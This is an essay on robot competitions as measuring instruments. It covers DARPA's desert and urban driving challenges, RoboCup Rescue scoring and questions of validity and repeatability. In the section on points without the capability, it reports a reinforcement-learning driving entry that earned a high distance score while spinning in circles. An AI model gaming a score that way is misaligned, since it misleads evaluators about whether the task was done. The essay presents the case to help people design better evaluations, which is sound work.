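# Robotics grand challenges as evaluation instruments: what their rules rewarded, and lessons for testing AI agents

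## What a robot competition measures

In a robot competition, teams bring robots to one place, attempt the same tasks under published rules and receive a score. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) began running such competitions in 1991, and two international robot soccer organisations, FIRA and RoboCup, followed in 1996 and 1997. In 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, the first of its series of large prize contests. Organisers want to speed up research and train students, and most also want to put on a good show.

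Competitions also produce measurements, which have long been scarce in robotics. Laboratories tend to report how their robot did on a task they chose, in the building where they built it, and the usual evidence is a video. *Robot Competitions* (Behnke, 2006) likens this "proof by video" to proof by example, because it shows that the robot worked once but not whether it would work again under slightly less controlled conditions. At a competition, the organisers choose the task, place and time. Failures also become public, which *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) counts as a benefit because researchers rarely publish them.

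### Experiments, datasets and contests

A laboratory experiment tests a specific hypothesis. The experimenter controls the conditions, varies the factor of interest and repeats the trial often enough to rule out luck. A contest aims to produce a ranking and a winner, as Fontana, Matteucci and colleagues (2017) point out in *RoCKIn Benchmarking and Scoring System*. Amigoni, in *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments*, finds that experiments and contests share many features, including defined settings and explicit measures of success, but differ in two ways. A contest examines a whole robot rather than one or a few abilities, and hardly anyone can repeat it under the same conditions, whereas other researchers can repeat a well-designed experiment.

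It makes sense to test whole robots, because a robot that sees well but grasps badly is of little use. However, a low score doesn't show which part failed. If a robot drops a cup, the camera's distance reading may have been wrong, the software may have chosen a bad grip, or a motor may have slipped.

Contests also allow very few runs, meaning timed, scored attempts at the course. At the 2018 World Robot Summit in Japan, 16 teams built robot cells to assemble a small belt drive from industrial parts. After months of work, each team got seven runs. *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) describes the format as two attempts at each of three tasks, with the better one counting, and one attempt at a fourth task whose parts the teams first learned about the day before.

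The other extreme is a benchmark dataset, a fixed collection of inputs with known correct answers. KITTI, for example, is a set of road recordings for testing the perception software of self-driving cars. Anyone can run a program on it repeatedly at almost no cost. But a dataset can test only perception, not driving, because the recording doesn't respond to the software. If the software steers left, the next frame still shows what happened when the original driver went straight.

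In *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*, Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2019) compare the KITTI dataset with DARPA's contests and RoboCup feature by feature. They describe KITTI's experiments as reproducible and automatic, and the contests' as neither. They also report that, unlike KITTI, the contests use physical robots and limit computing power and energy.

In the AI Driving Olympics, competitors submitted software instead of bringing robots. The software drove small camera-guided cars in a miniature town called Duckietown. A simulator scored about 2,000 submissions from about 110 users, and the organisers then ran the five best lane-following programs on real cars at a conference in Montréal in December 2018. One finalist, Vincent Mai, found that settings tuned for the simulator made the real car drive badly. Settings tuned on one real car did not fully carry over to the car at the venue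 either, and the lighting there interfered with the detection of lane markings.

Contests also differ from datasets because organisers can change them every year, which makes it harder for teams to tailor a system to the test. Helmer, Meger and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge*, and add that a contest can oversimplify the world as badly as a dataset can. In the contest they entered, robots searched a room for objects after learning from web images what those objects looked like. The organisers put the objects on tables with white tablecloths. A white background makes it easy to separate an object from its surroundings, so methods that depend on a clean separation could do well there and fail in an ordinary kitchen.

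### Scoring rule, course and intervention allowance

Three design choices largely determine what a contest measures. The scoring rule turns what happened in a run into points and a ranking. In the AI Driving Olympics, the program with the longest median distance over five runs won, and survival time, distance from the lane centre and time in forbidden zones only broke ties. The course is the physical or simulated place where the systems run, including its obstacles and tasks. The intervention allowance covers what people may do during a run and what the team loses in points, time or bandwidth when they help.

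The third of these needs the most explanation, because many contest robots don't act alone. Under teleoperation, a person (the operator) controls the robot's movements directly. In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a recent contest devoted entirely to teleoperation, teams built robots through which a distant person could see, touch and talk. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out tasks itself, while the operator chooses goals, checks plans and corrects errors. For example, the operator might click on a valve in a camera image, then review and approve the arm movement the software proposes. Under full autonomy, nobody gives the system any input after the start. DARPA's 2005 desert race came close to this. The vehicles could receive GPS and similar public navigation signals, and the organisers could pause or stop them remotely, but the teams could not send them anything.

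A score means something different at each point on this range. A teleoperated run measures the robot, the operator's skill and the control interface together, so a better joystick can raise the score as much as a better robot. Organisers can shift teams along the range without banning anything, for example by degrading communications (making the link between operator and robot slow, delayed or intermittent). Most contests with physical robots also need a policy on resets, where people physically help a robot that has fallen or is stuck, usually at a penalty.

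### Validity and repeatability

Two questions apply to any measuring instrument. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is meant to measure. Repeatability is the degree to which the same system would get the same score if tested again. (Reproducibility, a neighbouring term, concerns whether other people can set up the same test and confirm the result.)

The World Robot Summit shows how much one system's results can vary between runs. Only one team, FA.COM, completed the belt drive during the competition, and it needed 50 minutes and seven restarts. At an exhibition the next day, the same system did the job in under 20 minutes. Von Drigalski and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of how repeatable robots are once they are set up properly. It also means that the scored run was a poor guide to what the system could do a day later.

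The scoring rule affects how well a contest distinguishes reliable robots from unreliable ones. Many contests count a team's best run. If runs are independent and a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each, it succeeds at least once in *n* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With five runs, a robot that works half the time succeeds at least once 97% of the time, so it looks nearly the same as one that almost never fails. A median over five runs, as in the AI Driving Olympics, would distinguish them better.

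Validity is harder to check because it requires evidence about the capability from outside the contest. Overfitting to the course is a common way to lose it. A team overfits when it does well by relying on features of one test that would not carry over to other settings. At RoboCup in 1999, a small-size soccer team complained that the field's lines were 2 mm wider than the rules specified and that its vision system could not handle them. One of the organisers, who later co-wrote the paper by Anderson and colleagues, repainted the centre lines at two in the morning.

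### Points without the capability

A system can score well without having the capability being tested. In one AI Driving Olympics challenge, cars had to follow a lane with obstacles on it. One competitor trained an entry by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Daniele (2023) reports in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* that the entry got a high score for distance travelled while the car was just spinning in a circle, and blames poorly specified metrics.

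The written rules already said that going in circles would not affect the distance, so the gap was probably between the rule and the program that computed the score. Daniele's remark that the entry "originally" scored high suggests that somebody closed it. The problem did not affect the final, because the organisers judged every entry in the obstacle challenge too weak to run on real cars. It still shows that a score can pass one of the two tests above and fail the other, since a car that spins will presumably spin in all five runs, making its score highly repeatable but not at all valid.

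People find such gaps as readily as learning algorithms do. At the first grasping and manipulation challenge at IROS, a large annual robotics conference, the winning team stuck self-adhesive foam cubes to all the objects. Its robot, a Rethink Robotics Baxter, was otherwise not precise enough for the tasks, but it could grip the cubes. Von Drigalski and colleagues call this a clever solution that works around the manipulation problem. The weakness was in the course rather than the scoring arithmetic, because the objects were part of the course and the team could alter them.

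The same authors describe a milder case, the Amazon Picking Challenge, whose organisers wanted progress in grasping retail goods. A suction cup could lift the vast majority of the items, so the contest mostly tested object recognition. Using suction was not cheating, and it may be good enough for a warehouse, but it would be wrong to read the results as a ranking of robotic grasping.

### Can a competition be a benchmark?

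Researchers, mostly people who run or enter contests, have argued for two decades about how much to rely on such scores. Behnke, who wrote rules for RoboCup's humanoid league, calls competitions "ideal benchmarks" in the subtitle of a 2006 paper. The best argument for that view is that competitions make different designs comparable. Robots attempt the same task at the same time, outside their own labs, and the result does not depend on how teams describe their own work. As evidence that luck does not decide the outcome, Behnke notes that Team Osaka won the overall humanoid prize three years in a row. Those wins do make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the league measured skill at building humanoid robots in general or skill at that league's events. Behnke also concedes that the causes of a result are hard to diagnose, and proposes testing subsystems separately and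 requiring teams to publish technical descriptions.

Anderson and colleagues question the validity of robot competitions. They argue that fair play requires detailed rules, which invite teams to build special-purpose machinery to suit them. The result is close to the narrow laboratory demonstration that contests were supposed to replace. Their main example is RoboCup's small-size soccer league, where teams relied on fast omnidirectional drives, kicking devices, and dribbling bars that keep the ball attached to a moving robot. All of these were easier to develop than intelligent play. They also think the problem reinforces itself, because teams have a say in the rules and will not vote to ban a device they have invested in.

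HuroCup, a humanoid robot contest, discourages specialised designs by making each robot compete in a range of events. In 2009 a single robot had to enter eight, including a sprint, basketball, weight lifting and a climbing wall, and its scores were added up. A heavy throwing motor that helps in basketball is a handicap in the sprint. After about half the teams in 2004 used infrared distance sensors in the obstacle run, the organisers added gates and holes that such sensors detect poorly, and fewer teams used the sensors afterwards. This is decent evidence that changing a course changes what teams build, but it comes from the organisers' own account, which includes no test of whether HuroCup's winners were better robots outside the contest.

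A third group tried to redesign the contest. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) presents RoCKIn, a European project that specified its test apartment and test factory in enough detail for others to rebuild them, automated part of the scoring, gave teams several runs, recorded sensor data, and scored single functions separately from whole tasks. They report that only 52 of the 76 runs at the first event, in 2014, yielded complete data, and that the results were too few to support a statistical analysis of the differences between teams. Fontana and colleagues, from the same project, acknowledge three problems with using a contest for measurement: it is frantic when measurement needs care, it has to be a spectacle, and it is to some degree a unique event.

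The argument has since moved towards realism. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, who include Behnke, hold that contests compare systems on the same predefined task in structured settings and so give limited guidance about robots doing different jobs in public. They spent three years evaluating two cleaning robots and a library assistant in increasingly realistic conditions, with measures chosen for each job. They did not rank the robots, and direct numerical comparison between them remained limited. That seems to be the trade. A contest buys comparability by making everyone do the same thing in the same place, and the ranking it yields is good evidence about that thing in that place. Any wider claim depends on how the organisers set the scoring rule, the course and the intervention allowance, which differed a great deal among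 the major contests:

- 2004, 2005 and 2007: DARPA's driving challenges, two in the desert and one in a mock city with traffic.
- From 2001: RoboCup Rescue, a search for simulated disaster victims. Its physical arenas came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had first shown them at the AAAI contest in 2000.
- 2013 to 2015: the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which robots attempted disaster-response tasks such as opening valves.
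- 2013 to 2015: euRathlon, a European contest in mock emergencies, on land in 2013, at sea in 2014, and on land, at sea and in the air in 2015. The European Robotics League's emergency contests continued it.
- 2018 to 2021: the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a search for hidden objects, called artifacts, in tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves.
- 2023 to 2025: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, which had no robots. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software.

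## The DARPA driving challenges, 2004 to 2007

Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA decided that a cash prize would speed up the research. In the two desert races, a vehicle had to drive itself along a route of more than 130 miles in less than ten hours, and the fastest to do so won the entire prize. In the 2007 contest, judges also checked whether the vehicles obeyed traffic law.

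### The rules of the desert races

An early version of DARPA's *Rules*, from February 2003, already offered $1 million for the best "corrected time" and nothing for anyone else. The April version of DARPA's *Rules* set the limit at ten hours and made DARPA, rather than the teams, responsible for watching over the vehicles on the route. The second race, on 8 October 2005, kept this design but doubled the prize. Two accounts describe the procedure in detail: a report to Congress by DARPA (2006), and the winning team's description of its car by Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*. It went as follows:

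1. From 29 July, DARPA closed the area around the route to the teams, so that nobody could scout it.
2. Two hours before the start, each team received a file with 2,935 waypoints. For each one, the file gave the latitude and longitude, the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in, and a speed limit. The corridor was between 3 and 30 metres wide and generally followed the width of the road. A vehicle that strayed far outside it risked disqualification.
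3. DARPA staff started the vehicles by radio, five minutes apart. From then on each vehicle had to drive itself, with no person on board. (The rules also banned animals.)
4. A DARPA crew followed each vehicle in a pickup truck and could pause or stop it by radio.
5. The fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours won $2 million. A team got nothing for coming second or for covering part of the route.

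The pauses kept people safe, but they also meant that no vehicle had to overtake a moving one. When a fast vehicle caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could drive around it like any stationary obstacle. Stanley, the Stanford University car that won in 2005, kept catching up with H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle that had started just ahead. DARPA first paused Stanley twice, for 9 minutes and 20 seconds in all, to keep the two apart. Then, at mile 101.5, it paused H1ghlander, and Stanley passed it. The word "corrected" in the early rules presumably means that such pauses did not count towards a vehicle's time, since otherwise a fast vehicle would have lost time for catching up.

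### Distances and times

Fifteen vehicles started the first race, on 13 March 2004. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile route before it took a hairpin bend too fast. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. The scoring rule therefore could not separate the 15 vehicles, and anyone who wanted to compare them had to use the distances they covered, which earned no prize money.

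In 2005, 23 vehicles started and five covered the whole 132 miles:

| Team and vehicle | Average speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Racing Team (Stanley) | 19.1 mph | 6 h 53 min 58 s |
| Red Team, Carnegie Mellon (Sandstorm) | 18.6 mph | 7 h 4 min 50 s |
| Red Team Too, Carnegie Mellon (H1ghlander) | 18.2 mph | 7 h 14 min |
| Gray Team (KAT-5) | 17.5 mph | about 7½ h |
| Team TerraMax (TerraMax) | 10.2 mph | about 13 h |

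The speeds come from DARPA's report. The first three times are from socalTECH's *Robotic Vehicles Complete Challenge, Stanford Wins $2M* (2005), and the last two are calculated from the average speeds. DARPA's report gives Stanley's time as 6:53:08, but Thrun and colleagues also give 6:53:58, which better fits the roughly 11-minute lead that DARPA reports.

TerraMax, a very large truck, was about 80 miles into the route when DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it. Officials thought it could still finish within the limit of ten hours of driving, so they left it in the desert overnight with its engine running and let it continue at sunrise. It completed the route but exceeded the ten-hour limit.

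Of the 18 vehicles that did not finish, half stopped before mile 20 and one reached mile 81. DARPA emphasized the improvement over 19 months, from a best run of 5% of the route to four vehicles finishing within the time limit. The two routes were different, so the distances aren't directly comparable, but the change of route is very unlikely to explain an increase from 7 miles to 132. DARPA had said before each race that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the entire course, which suggests that both routes were physically drivable.

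A rule that pays only for finishing rewards reliability above all. If a vehicle fails at random, on average once every *m* miles, its chance of covering 132 miles without a failure is e<sup>−132/*m*</sup>. Stanford's engineers tracked *m*, counting a failure whenever the person in the driver's seat had to take over. In December 2004 Stanley failed about once a mile. By July 2005 it failed once every 20 miles, which would have given it roughly a 1 in 700 chance of finishing. For an even chance it needed to average 190 miles between failures.

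Stanley drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Even that leaves a lot of doubt about its reliability, because a car that fails every 140 miles on average would drive 418 miles without a failure about 5% of the time, yet would finish the race only 39% of the time. Still, a team that logs hundreds of miles knows more about its car's reliability than anyone could learn from the race.

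DARPA also evaluated teams before the race. It chose the 23 starters from 195 applicants by watching videos, visiting 118 teams and then running 43 vehicles on a 2.5-mile course at a speedway, with a narrow gate, a steep hill, parked obstacles and a tunnel that blocked GPS. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run there, but only five finished all three. DARPA reports that results at each stage correlated with results in the desert and takes this as validation of its selection methods, but it gives no correlation figures. Since all the stages tested similar driving, a correlation would show only that the tests were consistent with one another, not that they predicted how the vehicles would drive elsewhere.

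### Two ways to use two hours

The two leading teams used the route file very differently. Stanford processed it automatically with a laptop program that took about 20 seconds to smooth the corners of DARPA's corridor and calculate how fast the team's car, Stanley, could safely take each bend. Stanley got no other information about the route and relied on its sensors for the rest.

Its main sensors were five laser range finders on the roof, each of which measured a slice of the ground ahead. A simple way to find obstacles with them is to look for neighbouring points that differ in height by more than some threshold, say 15 cm. But the lasers measured the two points at slightly different moments, so even an error of less than half a degree in the software's estimate of the car's tilt could make flat road look like a wall. On test data, this method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as an obstacle.

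The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two measurements. So the software treated the height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time gap, and marked an obstacle only if

P(|*Z*<sub>1</sub> − *Z*<sub>2</sub>| > δ) > α

where *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> are the two heights, δ is the height threshold and α is a level of confidence, such as 0.05. The team did not choose these values by hand. A person drove the car over clear ground, and a learning program took the strip under the car as an example of drivable terrain and the strips on either side as examples of obstacles. It then adjusted the values until the software's labels matched these examples as well as possible. False obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

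The lasers could reliably find obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 mph. After studying the 2004 course, the team estimated that Stanley would have to reach 35 mph, so they added a colour camera, which can see farther but cannot easily tell road from rock. To interpret the camera's images, the software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, learned its colours, and looked for similar colours farther away, often out to 70 metres. When the car drove from pavement onto grass, the software adapted in less than a second. The software used the lasers to steer and the camera only to set the speed. If the camera did not show 40 metres of clear road, the software slowed the car to 25 mph.

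Stanley also slowed down on rough ground. After a hard jolt, the software cut the speed and then let it rise gradually with distance. This couldn't prevent the first jolt, but it softened later ones, since ruts tend to come in groups. Stanley's team used recordings of a human driver to set how hard a jolt to tolerate and how quickly to speed up again.

Thrun and colleagues attribute some of these choices to the contest itself. They write that the speed requirement drove many of the developments because it ruled out many classical techniques for off-road driving. They also say they treated the race as a software problem because of DARPA's remark about the ordinary pickup and the best vehicles' performance in 2004. The team knew its own reasons, but it was explaining them after winning. It also estimates that without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly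 finishing behind Sandstorm.

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, which ran both Sandstorm and H1ghlander, had people edit the planned route, a method Chris Urmson and colleagues described in 2006. The team had collected maps and overhead images of the region in advance. When the route file arrived, a large group of editors used computers to correct the planned path where it didn't match the road in the images and to review the speeds. The vehicles started with this detailed plan and used their sensors to adjust it along the way.

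The two teams also handled vibration differently. DARPA's report describes a Red Team laser on a stabilised mount with fibre-optic gyroscopes, which kept it steady while the vehicle shook. Stanford fixed its lasers to the roof and corrected the resulting errors in software.

Stanley's 11-minute win doesn't show that learned perception works better than an edited route, because the vehicles differed in almost everything else and each drove the course once. Both Red Team vehicles finished, so route editing was at least good enough for this course.

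### Is help before the start a form of intervention?

The race rules banned human control only once the vehicle set off, so editing the route beforehand did not count. But editing can also replace the vehicle's own perception with a person's judgement. If an editor sees a dangerous bend in a photograph and sets the speed there to 10 mph, the vehicle slows down just as it would if an operator had sent the command by radio at the bend. Editing is a weaker form of help, because the editor can't react to anything the photograph doesn't show, such as a new washout or a stopped vehicle.

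Stanford also relied on human judgement, because a person's driving set many of Stanley's parameters. But that person drove on other roads, before anyone knew the route, and the software could then handle roads that nobody on the team had seen. Route editing has to start over for every new route. It seems most useful to distinguish training on other roads, which builds a capability that the vehicle keeps, from editing, which supplies part of the answer to one test.

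There is still a decent case for allowing this help, because DARPA chose the route to represent military resupply missions, and an army sending out a convoy will usually have maps, overhead images and a few hours to plan. For that purpose, it makes sense to test the vehicle and its planners together. The finishing time is misleading if read as a measure of how the vehicle alone would cope with unknown ground. It also doesn't reflect how much work the help took, so twenty seconds on a laptop counts the same as two hours of work by a roomful of people.

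DARPA had also prepared the route for every team, in a file with more waypoints in the turns and lower speed limits where driving faster seemed unsafe. Those limits, or the bend speeds that Stanford's program had calculated in advance, set Stanley's speed on 68.2% of the course. The limits also narrowed the range of possible results, because a vehicle that always drove at the limit would have needed about six hours, only about an hour less than Stanley.

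### What the corridor left untested

Because the file specified the route, none of the vehicles had to plan one. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as primarily a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed in desert terrain. They acknowledge that their car could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

DARPA's corridor removed the need for navigation but still tested perception, because a vehicle could not simply follow the waypoints by GPS. Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest stretch, was a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. A bank of earth there reached well into the corridor, and Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the centre line. Stanley's team suspects that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places.

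The finishing time also did not reflect faults in the winning run. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each, nearly all between miles 22 and 35. The delays added nonexistent obstacles to its map, and the car swerved noticeably to avoid them four times. Once it drove onto a bank beside the road, and another time it swerved on an open lake bed. The bank happened to be drivable, so Stanley lost only some time. On Beer Bottle Pass, the same fault could have ended its race, and Carnegie Mellon would have won the $2 million.

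### The Urban Challenge: maps, missions and qualifying

The third contest tested much of what the desert races had left out. It took place on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, where vehicles had to merge, pass, park and take their turn at junctions among other moving vehicles. According to DARPA's archived account of the event, 89 teams applied. DARPA invited 35 of them to eight days of qualifying on three separate courses:

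- Area A was a tight loop of two-way traffic. The robots had to merge into it and out of it safely. Officials recorded the timing, and the human drivers in the traffic sounded their horns when a robot behaved aggressively.
- Area B was 2.8 miles long and tested whether a robot could stay in its lane. It included a row of parked cars and obstacles called "The Gauntlet", and a parking space that the robot had to find, enter and back out of.
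- Area C had four-way stop junctions, where the robot had to work out which vehicles had arrived before it and wait its turn. Later, officials blocked roads, and the robot had to notice, make a U-turn and plan another route.

In eight days the robots hit only one of the traffic cars. Each area tested a few skills, so the cause of a poor result there is easier to identify than the cause of a failure in a desert race. A robot that did well in Area B and badly in Area C probably could follow a lane but had trouble with other vehicles or replanning.

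For the final, DARPA replaced the corridor with two files. The road network file was a digital map with the GPS positions of the roads, lanes, stop lines and parking spaces. The mission file listed the checkpoints a vehicle had to visit, in order, and the vehicle chose its own route between them. Teams got the map on 1 November, when DARPA named the 11 finalists, or 24 hours before the race according to *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint study by two of the teams. They got the mission file only five minutes before launch.

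Five minutes is too short for a team to edit a 60-mile route by hand. DARPA says that the late release gave teams no advance knowledge of their missions and so made this a truly autonomous driving test, but it does not say whether it had Carnegie Mellon's editors in mind. The change made human work before the start less useful, but such work could still help because teams had the map for at least a day. Cornell University's team, for instance, drew artificial lanes by hand across the open areas on the map so that its software could treat them like ordinary roads.

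The final consisted of three missions, which differed for each team but totaled about 60 miles. The rules were looser than in the desert in that a team could recover its vehicle in the finishing area after each mission and reposition it for the next. During a mission, a DARPA driver followed each robot and could pause it by radio or shut off its engine. Thirty Ford Tauruses with professional drivers added traffic, so more than 50 vehicles were on the streets at once.

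### Judging by the driver's handbook

The Urban Challenge scored safe driving as well as speed. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged the driving, each with a copy of that year's California Driver Handbook. They noted unsafe or incorrect behaviour, which DARPA turned into time penalties, and staff worked through the night after the race to combine the infractions with the running times. This scoring rule measured more than the one used in the desert, but it put everything on one scale, so a careful, slow robot and a fast one that cut in on people could end up with the same total.

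By mid-morning almost half the field was out. TerraMax, a returning entrant, went astray in a parking lot, and officials stopped it just before it drove into the base's old shop. The University of Central Florida's car left the road and entered a carport. Six robots finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, Stanford's Junior $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin $500,000. Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money* reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team also finished but won no prize money.

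DARPA has published two incompatible versions of the finish. In its archived account, Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 p.m., and Boss followed a minute later. In a later DARPA timeline, Boss crossed first, at 1:43, and Junior arrived 19 minutes later. Since the robots started one at a time, Junior could have crossed the line first and still taken longer than Boss. Somebody may well have mistaken a 19-minute difference in running time for the gap between the arrivals.

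### What the streets lacked

In *DARPA announces semi finalists in robot challenge*, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, says that the vehicles "must perform as well as someone with a California Driver's License". The course could test only part of that standard. It had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The map marked the stop lines, so a robot could stop in the right place without recognising a sign. All the human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots. The final took place on one day in the desert, so it did not test driving in snow or heavy rain.

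It was reasonable to leave these things out of a first attempt, particularly the pedestrians, but a licensed driver deals with all of them routinely. Finishing the course showed that a robot could handle lanes, junctions and parking on mapped streets with cooperative traffic. That was a lot for 2007, but far less than the director's comparison suggests. The companies that later built self-driving cars had to work on what the course left out.

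One incident that Fletcher and colleagues reconstruct shows how much the professional drivers cooperated. Cornell's car, Skynet, had pulled out to pass a queue and was standing in the wrong lane when another robot, Ben, came towards it. Ben squeezed past. The DARPA driver following Ben drove up onto the kerb to leave room for whatever Skynet might do next, although Ben had already got past without needing to. The human driver was compensating for a robot whose behaviour was hard to predict, and a score for Skynet alone would not include that help.

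### The MIT and Cornell collision

That afternoon Skynet and MIT's car, Talos, bumped into each other at low speed. It was one of the first collisions between full-sized self-driving vehicles. Both cars had only scrapes and went on to finish. The two teams later compared the data their cars had recorded, so the cause is much better documented than the causes of most failures in robot contests.

The trouble started with how Skynet's software built its lane, which was by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines. This method works well on a straight road and badly in a sharp turn. At the entrance to the main circuit, concrete barriers took up a large part of the lane the software had built, and the planner kept the car within that lane. Small changes in the laser readings were enough to make the remaining gap appear too narrow, so Skynet braked, started and braked again.

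Then the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, which put a nonexistent obstacle on its map. Skynet braked hard. The false obstacle vanished after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked, and it backed the car up by about one length. Skynet moved forward, and the planner again found the turn impossible. This time it dropped the rule about staying in the lane, but it still found no path. The designers had forbidden a second reverse in this state, to stop the car from going back and forth forever, so Skynet waited for the error to clear.

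Talos arrived from behind and began to pass on the left. MIT's software sorted everything around it into static obstacles and moving objects, without trying to recognise cars. An object had to move faster than 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) to count as moving. The team had set this threshold high because Talos's changing viewpoint as it drove could make stationary things seem to move. As a result, the software treated a car creeping through a junction as stationary. Just as Talos was getting past, it turned right, close in front of Skynet, which had started to move forward.

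Fletcher and colleagues name three contributing factors. The cars had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, so they detected false obstacles and missed slow vehicles. Neither car anticipated the other's intended movements. Their planning software also gave too much weight to lanes and too little to how close another vehicle was. Fletcher and colleagues argue that the incident required an unlucky combination of assumptions in two different designs, since the robots had handled many equally complex situations without trouble.

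That is fair for this collision, but their own list of incidents makes MIT's weakness look less like bad luck. Earlier in the race, Talos mistook Caroline, a robot moving slowly towards it, for a static obstacle. Talos tried to drive between Caroline and a fence, and the two robots collided. Later, Talos turned across the path of Ben, which its software treated as a creeping static obstacle. The study lists seven collisions or close calls between robots in six hours, and Talos was in five of them, including both collisions. Its share may partly reflect the available data, because the researchers worked from their own cars' recordings and the public webcast and could easily have missed other teams' close calls.

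The list of finishers shows none of this. Talos finished after two collisions, while Caroline left the race shortly after one. Time penalties may have hurt MIT's result, but a total time doesn't distinguish slow driving from unsafe driving, or show whether a car would repeat its mistake. The results also can't show that the accident depended on which two robots happened to meet. On an empty street, Skynet would probably have hesitated at the turn, reversed needlessly and driven on, losing only time.

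Interventions by the judges make the runs even harder to interpret. At one point DARPA paused the University of Central Florida's car in the right-hand lane so that its chase vehicle could catch up. This helped cause a near miss, because Ben was already moving into that lane and DARPA had to pause it too to prevent a crash. Spectators could not always tell a pause from a failure. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes Cornell's car, Skynet, pulling out to pass some stopped vehicles and then freezing. This seems to be the traffic jam in which Skynet met Ben, and according to the reconstruction, Skynet stopped there because DARPA had paused it.

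The eleven robots drove less than 660 miles in total, since each had 60 miles to complete and nearly half dropped out early. Two collisions between robots in that distance, even gentle ones, are far more than anyone would accept from licensed California drivers.

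## RoboCup Rescue and the NIST test arenas

DARPA held each of its driving contests once, but RoboCup Rescue has taken place nearly every year, so its organisers could watch how teams responded to a rule and then change it. Unlike DARPA, they also let an operator drive the robot during a run, but for a lower reward.

*A Standard Test Course for Urban Search and Rescue Robots* (Jacoff, Messina and Evans, 2000) describes the NIST course as a reproducible simulation of a collapsed building that organisers could easily rearrange. It also names two difficulties in judging such robots: separating the "mind" from the body, and accounting for the interaction between robots and people. Many later rule changes address one or the other.

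### Coloured arenas and simulated victims

NIST called its arenas yellow, orange and red, from easiest to hardest. They contained a maze of walls, doors and raised floors, along with overturned furniture, rubble and objects meant to confuse particular sensors. By 2003, there were permanent arenas in the United States, Japan and Italy (Jacoff, Weiss and Messina, *Evolution of a Performance Metric for Urban Search and Rescue Robots*, 2003).

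The victims were clothed mannequins that gave off body heat and other signs of life, such as movement, moaning or carbon dioxide. NIST placed them in roughly the situations in which earthquake victims are found: half on the surface, 30% lightly trapped, 15% in voids under collapsed material and 5% entombed. In a 20-minute run, a team had to find victims, work out their condition and mark them on a map that a rescuer could follow. The team with the highest total score over seven runs, excluding its worst, won.

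### The 2003 score and the cost of an operator

Each victim was worth up to 50 points:

| Item | Maximum | How a team earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| Map quality | 10 | 10 for a map made automatically, with the operator's notes; 5 for a computer-made map that the operator corrected; 1 for a map drawn by a person |
| Location | 10 | 10 for placing the victim within the right cubic metre, 5 for the one next to it, 1 for anywhere else |
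| Signs of life | 10 | 3 each for heat and carbon dioxide, 2 for sound, 1 each for human form and motion |
| State | 5 | Using at least three signs to tell whether the victim was unconscious, semi-conscious or aware |
| Situation | 5 | Telling whether the victim was on the surface, lightly trapped, in a void or entombed |
| Tag | 10 | Reading a label in a hard-to-reach place near the victim |

A team lost 10 points for misreading a tag, 5 for bumping lightly into a victim or a wall, and 20 for hurting a victim or causing a further collapse. The judges then calculated the score for the run:

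score = Σ *w*(*V* − *P*) / (1 + *N*)<sup>2</sup>

For each arena, *V* is the points for victims, *P* is the penalties and *w* is the arena's weight (0.5 for yellow, 0.75 for orange and 1 for red). *N* is the number of operators, which included anyone who entered the operator station during the run. A reset counted as one more operator.

Jacoff and colleagues published the 2003 results with letters in place of team names. At the RoboCup event in Padua, Italy, Team A had the highest average. It used one operator and needed no resets. Its average run works out as follows:

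| Arena | Victims × points each | Penalties × points each | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.1 × 11.5 = 12.65 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Orange | 3.0 × 18 = 54.0 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.75 | 39.4 |
| Red | 1.3 × 14 = 18.2 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 1 | 16.7 |

The scores from the three arenas add up to 60.4 points. With one operator, the divisor is (1 + 1)<sup>2</sup> = 4, which gives 15.1, the average that Jacoff and colleagues report. With a second operator, the divisor would have been 9 and the same run would have scored 6.7. So a second operator was worth having only if the team earned at least 2.25 times as many points.

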